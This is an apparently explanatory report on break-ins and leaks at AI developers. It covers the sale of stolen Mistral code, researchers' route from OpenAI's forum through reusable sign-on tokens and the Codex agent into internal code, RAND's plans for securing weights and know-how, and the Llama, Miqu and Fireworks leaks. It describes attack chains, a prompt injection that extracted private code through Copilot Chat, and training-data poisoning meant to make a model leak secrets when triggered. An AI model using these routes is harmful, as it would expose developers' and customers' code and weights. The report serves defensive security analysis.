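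Other AI developers are the most suitable buyers for the stolen code, but they would mostly stay away. A legitimate company that bought it would risk lawsuits and prosecution, and its own employees might report it. A state-backed developer might worry less about these risks. Many others on a criminal forum have no use for training methods and would be more interested in any passwords left in the files. Those passwords lose their value as soon as Mistral changes them.

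Buyers also had little reason to trust the seller. TeamPCP promised an exclusive sale, but nobody can verify that a thief has deleted every other copy. If the code advertised in September was the same, that suggests the concern was real. The threat to publish everything after a week would have lowered the price further, because anyone who didn't mind sharing the code could wait and perhaps get it for free. The $25,000 was therefore mainly a payment for exclusivity that the group could not guarantee. Mistral would have faced the same problem if it had paid the group not to release the code.

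TeamPCP could also profit from selling Mistral's code at almost any price. It had infected packages from many organisations in one campaign, so stealing Mistral's code took little extra effort.

The closest comparison is GitHub's code, which TeamPCP offered from $50,000 and later said had drawn an offer of $95,000. Both figures come from the seller, who had a reason to claim a high offer in order to attract a higher one. The opening prices come to about $56 per repository for Mistral and $13 for GitHub. This is a crude measure, because a repository can range from a few pages of notes to an entire product, but it doesn't suggest that the thieves thought Mistral's code was unusually poor.

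At $25,000, Mistral's code was too expensive for a lone professional (OC2 on RAND's scale), but the price was only 2.5% of the most that a criminal syndicate (OC3) can spend on an operation. A syndicate could have bought the code even if it lacked the skill or patience to break in. A company that estimates its risk only from the groups able to get past its defences will miss such buyers.

The price is even harder to interpret because Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, such as Mistral Large 4, but not everything about how it trains them. Its training code may therefore be more secret than its weights, and a competitor might learn more from the repositories than from the models it can already download. Only Mistral and whoever has a copy know whether these repositories contained anything of that kind.

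## How researchers reached OpenAI's internal code in July 2026

Three researchers at Hacktron AI, a small security startup, reached OpenAI's internal code in June 2026. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* places them in India. They broke into the public forum where OpenAI's customers discuss its products, used it to take over an employee's ChatGPT account, and found that the account could open the company's internal repositories. They did this without compromising an employee's computer, whereas the attackers who took code from Mistral and GitHub started with poisoned software on a developer's device. The researchers told OpenAI the same day.

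*Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) dates the work to June, but the researchers' own account, *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), gives 23 to 25 July. July is almost certainly right, because the researchers used an AI model that Anthropic released on 24 July, and the maker of the forum software published its warning on 28 July.

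The researchers' account is first-hand and gives times to the hour. OpenAI has confirmed the main points in short comments. Most of what is known about the repository's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for a 17 September story.

### From the forum to the repository

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, a widely used program for online discussion. Users can attach pictures to their posts, and Discourse passed some formats to a free image library for conversion. The library had a flaw that let a specially prepared picture run an attacker's code on the forum's server. Its developers had corrected the faulty code about a year earlier but had not described the change as a security fix, and nobody had carried it over into the version the forum was using. Hacktron could therefore use a flaw whose fix had been overlooked, rather than one with no fix, as the Aurora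 intruders had needed.

OpenAI lets people log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, an arrangement called single sign-on. A central service checks who the user is and gives the forum a token, a string of characters that stands in for the password. A token for the forum should work only there, so control of the forum should not have given the researchers access to anything else. But according to *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Journal's story by the Chinese business outlet 中新经纬, the tokens on the forum's server also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees.

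This second flaw was OpenAI's own and had nothing to do with Discourse, as *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了* (李) emphasises. *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) goes further and treats the sign-on flaw as the real failure, since without it a break-in at a community site would have been unpleasant but contained. That seems fair, because a company that uses outside software has to expect flaws in it but can limit what a compromised forum gives access to.

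The researchers, rootxharsh and colleagues, write that they picked the forum because they suspected it would lead to OpenAI's other services. They can't have been very surprised that the tokens worked, although the Journal's story describes them as surprised. Their timeline is below, with the model's release date taken from 李.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers start examining how Discourse handles pictures |
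| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5, and the researchers switch to it |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | They gain control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI |
| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | They use an employee's account to propose a change to internal code, tell OpenAI and stop |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms a fix, about 14 hours after the report |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes a warning and instructions for updating |
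| 1 September | OpenAI pays a bounty of $6,500 |

The researchers entered the employee's account several hours after their first report, while OpenAI was still working on the fix. They wanted to show how far the flaw reached. Without that evidence, a report of a compromised forum might have looked minor, but getting it meant using a real employee's access.

### Why one identity was enough

The employee had connected the account to OpenAI's GitHub organisation so that Codex, the company's programming agent, could work on internal code. Codex reads files and proposes changes using the permissions of the person instructing it. Anyone who controlled the account could also instruct Codex, so the researchers did not need the employee's laptop or a separate GitHub password.

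In Operation Aurora, the attackers moved laterally by getting into particular employees' computers. At OpenAI, the researchers moved from one account to the next through connections that the company and its employee had set up for convenience. This activity is hard to distinguish from ordinary work because engineers ask Codex to open internal repositories all day.

The single account was more valuable because of how OpenAI stores its code. Its main repository is a monorepo, which holds the code of many projects so that engineers can change several of them together. The researchers' proposed change was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers proposals and reported problems in one sequence, so the repository had already collected more than a million of them. GitHub grants read access to a whole repository, not to parts of it, so restricting employees to the repositories they need achieves little at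 a company that keeps most of its code in one.

One person's permissions were enough to read the code, but changing it required a further step. Codex submitted a pull request, a proposed edit that takes effect only if someone accepts it, for a documentation file. OpenAI did not accept it. The researchers weren't trying to get it accepted, so the case doesn't test how well OpenAI's reviewers would catch a disguised backdoor.

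GitHub was only one of the services within reach. rootxharsh and colleagues note that people can also connect Slack (a workplace messaging service) and email to ChatGPT and Codex, though they do not report opening either at OpenAI. Messages can also contain valuable know-how. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that a hacker took details of OpenAI's AI designs from that system in 2023 but did not affect the systems that held the models' code. With an account connected to both messages and code, an intruder would not have to break into each separately. 李 concludes that companies should protect AI agents' credentials almost as strictly as administrators' credentials.

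OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, appears to share the concern. In *The Defender’s Window*, he describes using the company's models to search its own systems for "overly privileged identities, or unintentional trust boundaries". The second term fits the forum closely, since a public website had unintentionally become a way to obtain an employee's permissions.

### What the AI models contributed

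The researchers did much of the technical work with Claude. On 23 July they gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse software and asked it to look for security problems in the image library. According to 中新经纬, the model was a special version that Anthropic offers only to qualified security professionals. With little guidance, it found that the library lacked some fixes its developers had already made. Attackers have long found flaws in much the same way, by comparing a program before and after a fix.

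Using the flaw was harder. Deutscher reports that Opus 4.8 produced an attack that worked on the researchers' own copy of Discourse but failed against OpenAI's forum. The forum had a standard safeguard that places a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker cannot know in advance where to aim. Anthropic released Opus 5 the next day. Within hours, it produced an attack that worked despite the safeguard, then adapted it to the kind of processor Discourse uses. The researchers went from first looking at the forum to reaching the internal repository in less than 72 hours.

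Trent objects to headlines that credit Claude with the break-in. He says a model helped write one attack, while people chose the target, found the weak point in the forum and used the sign-on flaw. This is mostly right but slightly understates the model's role, because Opus 4.8 also identified the flaw after the researchers told it which library to examine.

It is hard to say how much time the models saved. The best evidence is that Opus 5 succeeded at a task Opus 4.8 had just failed, with the same people and the same target, but Opus 5 may have benefited from Opus 4.8's work. No equally skilled team tried the same task without AI. 李 says this kind of attack used to require a great deal of manual analysis and debugging, which suggests a large saving, but gives no figure.

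The 72 hours also don't include the team's preparation. The team had been studying leading AI companies for a few months and already knew OpenAI's services well. One of the three, Mohan Pedhapati, had earlier helped find a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser that exposed users' sign-in tokens for other websites. *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, by Pedhapati and sudi, describes that flaw. Someone with the same models but without this experience might not have thought of the forum.

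Three people worked for three days, a total of nine days of labour, which is less than the several weeks RAND allows a lone professional (OC2 on its scale of attackers). The team's skill and months of preparation raise the estimate, perhaps towards the bottom of OC3. The operation was still far smaller than those RAND attributes to leading state-sponsored groups. If models keep taking over the slow technical steps, attackers will need to spend less than the 2024 budgets in RAND's table to achieve the same result.

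### What the researchers could see

People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the monorepo contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", as quoted by Deutscher. 中新经纬 compares these to a secret recipe that makes the models faster and more efficient. The secrets would count as what RAND calls algorithmic insights, and a rival developer might gain a lot from them.

It is less clear how much of the code anyone looked at. rootxharsh and colleagues say they chose their demonstration to avoid learning anything sensitive. According to 中新经纬, OpenAI reviewed its GitHub records and found "limited" reading of private repositories' metadata (such as names and dates) and of code changes. A record of a change normally shows the lines added or removed, so some code may have been visible. The two statements are compatible if Codex read a little to prepare the pull request and the researchers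 did not study what it read.

OpenAI evidently had better logs than most of the companies George Kurtz described in 2010. This was also an easy case, because the researchers had told OpenAI when they had access and what they had done, and the records were recent.

### What is known about the weights

The Journal's unnamed sources also said that the monorepo should not contain model weights. This is the only direct statement about weights in the public accounts of the case, but it is worded as an expectation and concerns only one repository. OpenAI's comment, as relayed by 中新经纬, covers GitHub and does not mention weights.

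The statement is plausible, since developers rarely keep files of several terabytes alongside source code. But it leaves open whether the same employee could have reached the weights somewhere else. That would depend on the employee's job, which other services the account was connected to, and whether OpenAI had separate controls on access to weights. None of this is public. The researchers do not report looking for weights, and they stopped at 15:30 on the day they got in.

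Configuration files or access keys left in the repository could also have helped an intruder find the weights later, but no source reports whether OpenAI's monorepo contained either. The case is therefore good evidence that a single identity could reach a frontier developer's code, but it provides no evidence either way about access to the weights.

### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI fixed its side of the problem quickly, within about 14 hours on a Saturday, but the researchers helped by filing a formal report and contacting friends at OpenAI directly. A thief would not have alerted the company, and the public accounts do not say whether OpenAI had noticed anything before the report arrived. Brockman writes that AI now sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before people see them. It is unknown whether the forum, the tokens or the pull request set off such an alert.

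It is also unknown how long the route had been open and whether anyone else had used it. rootxharsh and colleagues say that any employee or customer who logged in to the forum before the fix could have lost control of their account. The researchers had access for only about ten hours, so this case doesn't show whether OpenAI would detect an intruder who stayed for months, as the one at F5 did.

The $6,500 bounty looks small for a route to code of this importance. It covered only the sign-on flaw. OpenAI explained that its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, explicitly excluded tests of the Discourse-hosted forum. In November OpenAI raised its highest payout, for exceptional critical findings, to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), about 26 times what the three received. The rule on scope may matter more than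 the sum, because excluding a system gives honest researchers, but not criminals, a reason to stay away from it.

OpenAI has since brought in more outside help. Brockman said in September that a serious security audit had found and fixed some significant problems, and on 2 November OpenAI announced another round of internal testing with the security firm Cathedral. It has also partnered with Hacktron to look for flaws in its systems.

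## Copies and access paths: RAND's security plans for weights and for know-how

An account like the one that gave access to OpenAI's repository might also lead to a model's weights, depending on how many copies of the weights the developer keeps, where it keeps them, and which people and programs can reach each one. Developers rarely publish these details. The fullest public descriptions of how a developer might arrange them are two plans from RAND, one for weights (2024) and one for know-how (2026). Both rest mainly on expert judgement, and neither describes what a particular company does.

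### How the researchers made the plans

For the 2024 plan, RAND interviewed six national security officials, six people from the security industry, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider-threat specialists. The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, from guessing passwords to seizing a data centre by military force. They generally included a vector only if they could find a real case of its use against a digital system. The exceptions were some new attacks on AI systems that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

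The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each level of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success and a score of 5 more than 80%, against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) defences. The scores are less precise than they look, because most experts commented on a minority of the vectors and the published scores are the researchers' sense of where opinion was centred, not averages. An attack also counts as a success if it helps the thief make progress, even if the thief doesn't get the weights.

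For the 2026 plan, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed in writing. The team also held eight interviews. Experts gave yes-or-no judgements on whether each attack was feasible, and the team combined the answers into a five-point score. A high score could therefore mean that many experts thought an attack was barely possible, whereas in 2024 it meant the attack would probably work. The 2026 plan does not include the full results, so readers can't compare the two sets of scores.

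Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both plans, so the second is more an extension of the first than an independent check on it. Security specialists also had a large part in each. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security firm Irregular, co-wrote the 2024 plan, according to the firm's short notice *Securing AI Model Weights*. Only one of the 20 experts consulted for the 2026 plan is listed under AI research. The ratings are good evidence of which attacks experienced people take seriously, but weaker evidence of how often those attacks succeed or what the defences would cost a research team.

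The 2026 plan for know-how lists 44 attack vectors, and the 2024 plan for weights lists 38. These totals depend on how finely each plan divides the attacks, so they don't measure how many kinds of attack each target is exposed to or how hard it is to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six of the 44 as new and describe the other 38 as inherited from 2024, but only 30 of those appear in the older list. The remaining eight, which include seduction and front companies, have no separate entry there. The 2026 plan also drops eight of the 2024 entries, including password guessing and distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

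Of the six new vectors, three involve watching or listening: from outside a building, through devices hidden inside it, or over someone's shoulder. Two involve people, either former employees who remember what they worked on or current ones whom a friendly stranger draws into conversation. In the last, an attacker poisons training data so that a company's own model later copies out secrets when triggered. Watching and talking are of little direct use for stealing weights, because no one can take in 2 TB of numbers that way.

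### Know-how is more than code

RAND's term "algorithmic insights" only partly overlaps with source code. It excludes weights, raw data and public methods. The code for a billing page contains no such insights, and the knowledge that a promising method failed may never appear in the code. Comparing the two plans is therefore not quite the same as comparing weights with code.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' heads. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief who wanted a complete training pipeline, with its tens of thousands of lines, would still need the code. The plan's points about conversation and memory apply to ideas, while its warnings about laptops,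 build systems and outside services apply to code as well.

### Where a weight file goes

RAND considers five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment and on-premises deployment. A model may pass through all five.

During training, the weights occupy the memory of perhaps thousands of processors, and the developer saves checkpoints to storage. Customers don't need to reach these machines, so they are easier to cut off from the internet than the ones that later serve the model. RAND expects training at SL5 to take place on a completely isolated network.

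Researchers then fine-tune the finished model, test it and examine how it works inside. For this they need few copies of the weights but a lot of freedom in how they use them. RAND points out that popular software for debugging and studying models gives users full access to the weights, which lets them make a copy.

In internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model. In public deployment, customers' programs send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the servers return text and sometimes the likelihood of each possible next token. Some customers can also pay to have the model fine-tuned. Customers don't need to see the weights for any of this. A popular model probably has most of its copies in public deployment.

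On-premises deployment means that another organisation runs the model on its own machines, so the developer no longer controls the building or the staff. This is hard to reconcile with RAND's rule that, from SL3 upwards, no third-party service may have access to the weights. For SL5, RAND proposes a sealed device that can run or fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. Banks and internet authorities already protect their most important encryption keys with similar devices. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device for AI models, and many questions were open, such as how to copy weights safely between devices when demand rises.

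The environments with the most copies are thus where people need the least access to the weights. Researchers need the most access, but only to a few copies.

### Why encryption doesn't protect a running model

A developer can encrypt weights in storage, and RAND expects this even at SL1. A thief who steals the disk but not the key then gets nothing useful. Encryption protects weights travelling across a network in the same way. To answer a request, however, a processor has to multiply numbers from the request by the weights, and ordinary processors do this with unencrypted numbers. The server therefore obtains the key, decrypts the weights and keeps them in memory while the model is running, which may be around the clock for a popular product. An intruder who controls the server's software may be able to read them there.

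Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrators can read. The weights arrive encrypted, an approved program decrypts them inside the protected area, and only the model's answer leaves it.

RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing to protect weights properly. The hardware must resist physical tampering. The encryption key must be generated inside the protected area and never leave it. The processor must run only audited, signed code that cannot output the weights or the key. An intruder who took over the server would then find only encrypted data. To get the weights, they would have to find a flaw in the hardware or the approved code, or deceive the people who sign it. Confidential computing would not prevent misuse of the ordinary interface,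 such as distillation, because the model must still return answers to users.

In mid-2024, RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. It also judged that the technology was not ready for production use on graphics processors, where the versions available at the time offered no protection against physical attack. That assessment is more than two years old and may not apply to the hardware of December 2026. The three conditions are still a useful test for a developer choosing processors, since companies use confidential computing for many purposes and a product sold under that name may not meet all three.

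### Many copies in a few kinds of place

A rough calculation shows how many copies of a model might be in memory at once. Suppose a developer serves one model on 100,000 processors and each running copy needs 16 of them:

**100,000 ÷ 16 = 6,250 copies**

If the model takes up 2 TB, each processor holds 125 GB of it. At 4 bits per parameter, the model fits on four such processors, so the same fleet could hold 25,000 copies. These round numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

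A thief needs only one copy. Whether having thousands makes theft easier depends on whether the machines go wrong separately or together. Suppose each running copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of some mistake that exposes it, such as a wrong setting. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 6,250 copies is exposed during the year is:

**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^6,250 ≈ 46%**

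If all the servers are identical and the only possible mistake is in their shared software, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000, but the mistake exposes every copy at once. A real fleet falls somewhere in between. At SL3, RAND wants developers to keep a protected reference version of the software and frequently compare every machine with it. This makes separate mistakes rarer and easier to find, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the reference version.

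A company with 1,000 engineers might have 1,000 laptops with a copy of its main repository, far fewer than 6,250. But laptops vary much more than inference servers do. Each has its own mix of packages and editor extensions, and engineers take many of them to conferences or keep them at home. The code is also stored on build systems and outside services such as GitHub. Engineers paste parts of it into chat and documents, and contractors may have copies.

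Coding assistants are another route to source code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to a company's whole codebase can reveal code to a user who isn't allowed to open it. They cite CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. An attacker could extract code and access keys from a victim's private repositories by planting instructions in text that the assistant would read.

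Weights can have more copies than code, but the copies sit in fewer kinds of place, so there are fewer kinds of place to defend. If researchers copy weights wherever it is convenient, this no longer holds, and one forgotten checkpoint on a spare server could undo the protection around all the other copies. RAND's experts gave leading state-sponsored groups (OC4) a score of 5, meaning a better than 80% chance of success, for exploiting additional, less secure copies of sensitive data.

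### What developers would have to do

Each level for know-how assumes the developer has already taken the measures for weights at that level. The table lists some of the main measures from SL2 upwards.

| Level | For weights | Added for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops. Regular searches for stray copies or a system that prevents them | Sensitive research only for teams that need it. Encrypted devices and exit procedures for leavers |
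| SL3 | A few central storage locations. Narrow interfaces that make copying difficult | Formal compartments with access lists. Staff screening, monitoring of unusual behaviour, no personal devices |
| SL4 | Physically separate machines, connected through special-purpose hardware. Confidential computing when available | Separate encryption keys for each compartment. Limits on travel and remote work |
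| SL5 | Completely isolated networks or sealed devices | Staff confined to one top compartment. No remote work, possibly housing on site |

The SL2 rule keeps weights off engineers' laptops, so a poisoned package on a laptop can't copy them. It can still steal the engineer's credentials, so SL3 limits what those credentials allow. At that level, authorised staff can use the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. Researchers might send numbers into the model and get results back, or pass corrections through it for fine-tuning, without reading the weights.

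Such interfaces are hard to design safely. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight. Someone could copy the whole model by calling it once for every weight. For research that needs more freedom, RAND suggests either capping how much data can come out or letting people work in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. It proposes that at most 50 people have direct access in an isolated room and at most 20 be able to make copies. Each full copy would also need approval from several people, including a senior executive.

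SL4 is meant to stop attackers who can get past software defences, so its most important limits have to be in hardware. The machines that hold weights connect to the outside only through simple devices that cannot run arbitrary programs. Changes to the interface code have to wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder with several employees' accounts cannot propose and approve one overnight. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements. A developer that rents computing would need at least a separate room for its machines.

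The main measure for protecting know-how is to divide it into compartments so that no employee or intruder can reach all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company where Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Dr. Chen's manager asks the other team for a summary. At level 3, the recipe belongs to a compartment with a codeword, and someone with access writes a version that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. At level 4, two people have to approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying the recipient. At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary arrives on a disk or drive that two people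 have to handle together.

The drawback is that Dr. Chen has to rely on someone else to judge what is relevant, and the summary might leave out an important detail.

### Insiders

RAND doesn't expect an SL2 system to stop insiders, though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Its experts gave criminal groups (OC3) a score of 4 for both bribery and extortion, which means a 60–80% chance that an attempt would bring them closer to a poorly defended company's weights. Training someone to get hired is harder, and criminal groups score 1 for it, while leading state-sponsored groups score 3 and the top-priority operations of the most capable states score 5.

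Recruiters can hide whom they work for and choose a story to suit the employee, so an employee can help a foreign state without meaning to. RAND observes that someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might help a stranger who claims to want to slow it down.

To steal weights, an employee must either be one of the few people with direct access or find a way around the interface, and must then get a very large file out. But an employee may already know enough to take know-how without copying anything. Exit interviews and confidentiality agreements can discourage people from sharing what they remember, but can't make them forget it. Know-how can also be stolen in files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 US indictment of a former employee of a large technology company, whom prosecutors accuse of uploading proprietary technical information and leaving to start a new firm.

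RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make it easy for colleagues to report concerns. But most of the cases had no such warning, and the figure covers only people who were caught.

### What the experts disagreed about

Experts consulted for both plans largely agreed on the first two levels, which consist mostly of ordinary good practice. They disagreed much more about protection against states. In 2024, some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Some said weights could not be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people. Others considered this unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

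In 2026, some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the money, but most of those who had worked in intelligence considered them essential. The intelligence veterans may know of attacks that others have never seen, or they may be used to workplaces where these costs are normal.

The sharpest dispute was over measures that slow research down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that both sides mostly accepted that strict security would be expensive and that the threat was real, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it for a given company. More expert ratings are unlikely to settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on how valuable the secrets are and who would bear the loss.

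Narrow interfaces and isolated machines mostly burden engineers who work with weights, while strict protection of know-how burdens anyone who knows something important. At level 4, such staff would need approval for foreign travel, and those with the most sensitive knowledge would have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure. Some would probably prefer to work for a competitor and would take their knowledge with them.

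### Is know-how really harder to protect?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that know-how is far harder to contain than weights. But each security level for know-how includes the corresponding measures for weights and adds others, so know-how could not have turned out to be easier to contain.

They argue mainly that a company can centralise weights on secured servers, while know-how spreads through code, documents and people. This is true of the stored master copies but less true of the 6,250 running copies in the example, which are on machines that have to answer strangers' requests all day. RAND wrote in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that no developer could yet reach SL5.

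The argument still has force because people can use weights without reading them. A customer only sends and receives text, so a developer can restrict the interface on every inference server without affecting the customer. Engineers, however, have to read code to change it, and they can photograph or remember anything they read. A company could keep its code off laptops and have engineers edit it on a remote server, but a training pipeline of 50,000 lines fills only 1,000 screens at 50 lines each, which an intruder with one engineer's access could record in a day.

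The claim therefore seems right for ideas that people carry in their heads, whoever the attacker is. For code, it seems right against criminals and ordinary insiders, who can choose among many badly protected places. It is less certain against the most capable states, which may also be able to break into a well-defended inference server, and any group of 16 processors in the example holds the complete model.

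## Weights that have leaked, and an intrusion at an inference host

RAND's plans mostly concern copies of weights inside a developer's own systems. In the publicly known cases, the weights got out through copies held by others. Meta's first Llama models leaked in 2023 from researchers' copies, and a Mistral model leaked in 2024 from a customer's copy. In October 2026, intruders reached some customers' model weights at Fireworks, a company that runs and trains models for others.

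Mistral and Fireworks have confirmed the main facts of their cases. The most detailed account of how Llama spread comes from someone who helped spread it.

### Llama, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023 and sent a download link for the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. Within days the full set was on BitTorrent, according to a letter from two US senators (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). The BitTorrent link first appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent users who have downloaded parts of a file pass them on to others, so the owner can't stop the sharing by shutting down one server.

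The models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Together they take up 236 GB at 16 bits per parameter (118 billion parameters in all), about an eighth of the earlier 2 TB example.

An independent AI researcher known as shawwn published a first-hand account of the next few hours. He started downloading the files through BitTorrent, but the transfer was going to take more than 16 hours. In the part he had already downloaded, he found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently included it by accident. The link still worked, and he used it to download the models from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second. At that speed 236 GB takes 18 minutes, which fits his recollection that he was trying out the model within half an hour.

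He told others about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Ninety minutes later he had put a full copy on a storage service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Most such services charge for each gigabyte downloaded, so giving away a popular model can cost thousands of dollars, but this one did not charge for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded the models from there.

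The leaked weights were not quite ready to use. Many early users thought Llama was poor, and shawwn traced this to the settings in Meta's accompanying program, which made the choice of each word too random and did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. After changing them, he thought the largest model came close to OpenAI's GPT-3, and he put the cost of running it at about $2 an hour for one rented processor. RAND's short list of what a thief needs besides the weights therefore leaves out some practical skill, but in this case one enthusiast supplied it within days.

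shawwn doubted that the leaker worked for Meta. He expected the company to be able to identify the person by comparing the link in the leaked files with its list of links sent out. There appears to be no public record of Meta naming anyone. Meta told the news site Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still believed in its release strategy, as quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A commenter there suspected a publicity stunt, because someone had posted the BitTorrent link on Meta's own public GitHub page for Llama and Meta had left it up for days.

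The senators called Meta's protections "seemingly minimal". They asked how many researchers it had approved and whether it had considered offering access through an API instead. RAND's Sella Nevo agreed that Meta had hardly guarded the weights, but he was less troubled. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, he said Meta gave the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway.

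In the same interview Nevo gave a calculation that helps explain why such an arrangement rarely lasts. Suppose 50 employees can copy a company's weights, and the company is 98% sure of each of them. If they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is:

**0.98^50 ≈ 36%**

A developer usually knows outside recipients less well than its own staff, and the recipients may far outnumber the staff. Even if the developer is 99% confident that each of 500 recipients will keep the weights private, the chance that all of them will is less than 1%.

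### Miqu, 2024

Around 28 January 2024, the user "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan. The poster didn't say who had made the model, so its first users had to work that out.

VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes the clues to the model's origin. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and did unusually well on common tests. One machine learning scientist wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning compressed to fewer bits per parameter. The "70b" in the name indicates 70 billion parameters, which would take up 140 GB at 16 bits each and 35 GB at 4 bits, small enough to fit on an ordinary memory stick.

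Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, and that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak. It is unclear whether Mistral used it to identify the customer.

Mistral made little effort to get the model back. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the company seemed to have no plans to remove the files, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Removing them would probably have achieved little, because another user had already converted the model back to an uncompressed format. This can't restore the precision lost in quantizing, but it makes the model easier to fine-tune.

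Mensch described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, which Meta had published openly. But The Decoder reports that Miqu matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most early tests, and in some it beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as a service. The customer's employee who leaked the file gave away something close to a product that Mistral was charging for.

### The two intrusions at Fireworks

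The Fireworks case began with break-ins, unlike the Llama and Miqu leaks. Fireworks runs open AI models for more than 10,000 companies and lets them train models on its machines.

On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder used them to read settings that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs (automated tests of a model). Those settings included access keys for other services. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

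The second intrusion began with a security incident on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, as Greig reports, the intruders used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorized workload there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal, cites an unnamed person who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

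Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October and a longer, considerably different one on 9 November, after the security firm Palo Alto Networks helped it investigate.

| Kind of data | Bulletin of 9 October | Bulletin of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' stored keys and tokens | Accessed in a limited number of accounts | Accessed in a limited number of accounts |
| Account and billing information | Not reported | Accessed |
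| Datasets | No evidence of access | Accessed in a limited number of accounts |
| Model weights | No evidence of access | Incomplete weights accessed in a limited number of accounts |
| Prompts and answers passing through the service | No evidence of access | No evidence of access |

The "other AI-related data" in Greig's report therefore very probably included weights. Claims Journal links the incomplete models to the first intrusion, in which Fireworks had initially seen no sign of access to models.

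"Incomplete" could mean that the intruders got only parts of some weight files, or that they got checkpoints from unfinished training runs. 杨 uses a Chinese word for "unfinished", which favours the second reading. A thief could run a checkpoint, but a few pieces of a weight file would be much less useful.

It isn't public whose models these were. Since Fireworks specialises in open models, many were probably fine-tuned versions of models that anyone can download. If so, a thief would mainly gain what the customer had added, such as skill at a particular task. That could hurt the customer, but it would be a much smaller loss than the theft of a closed frontier model.

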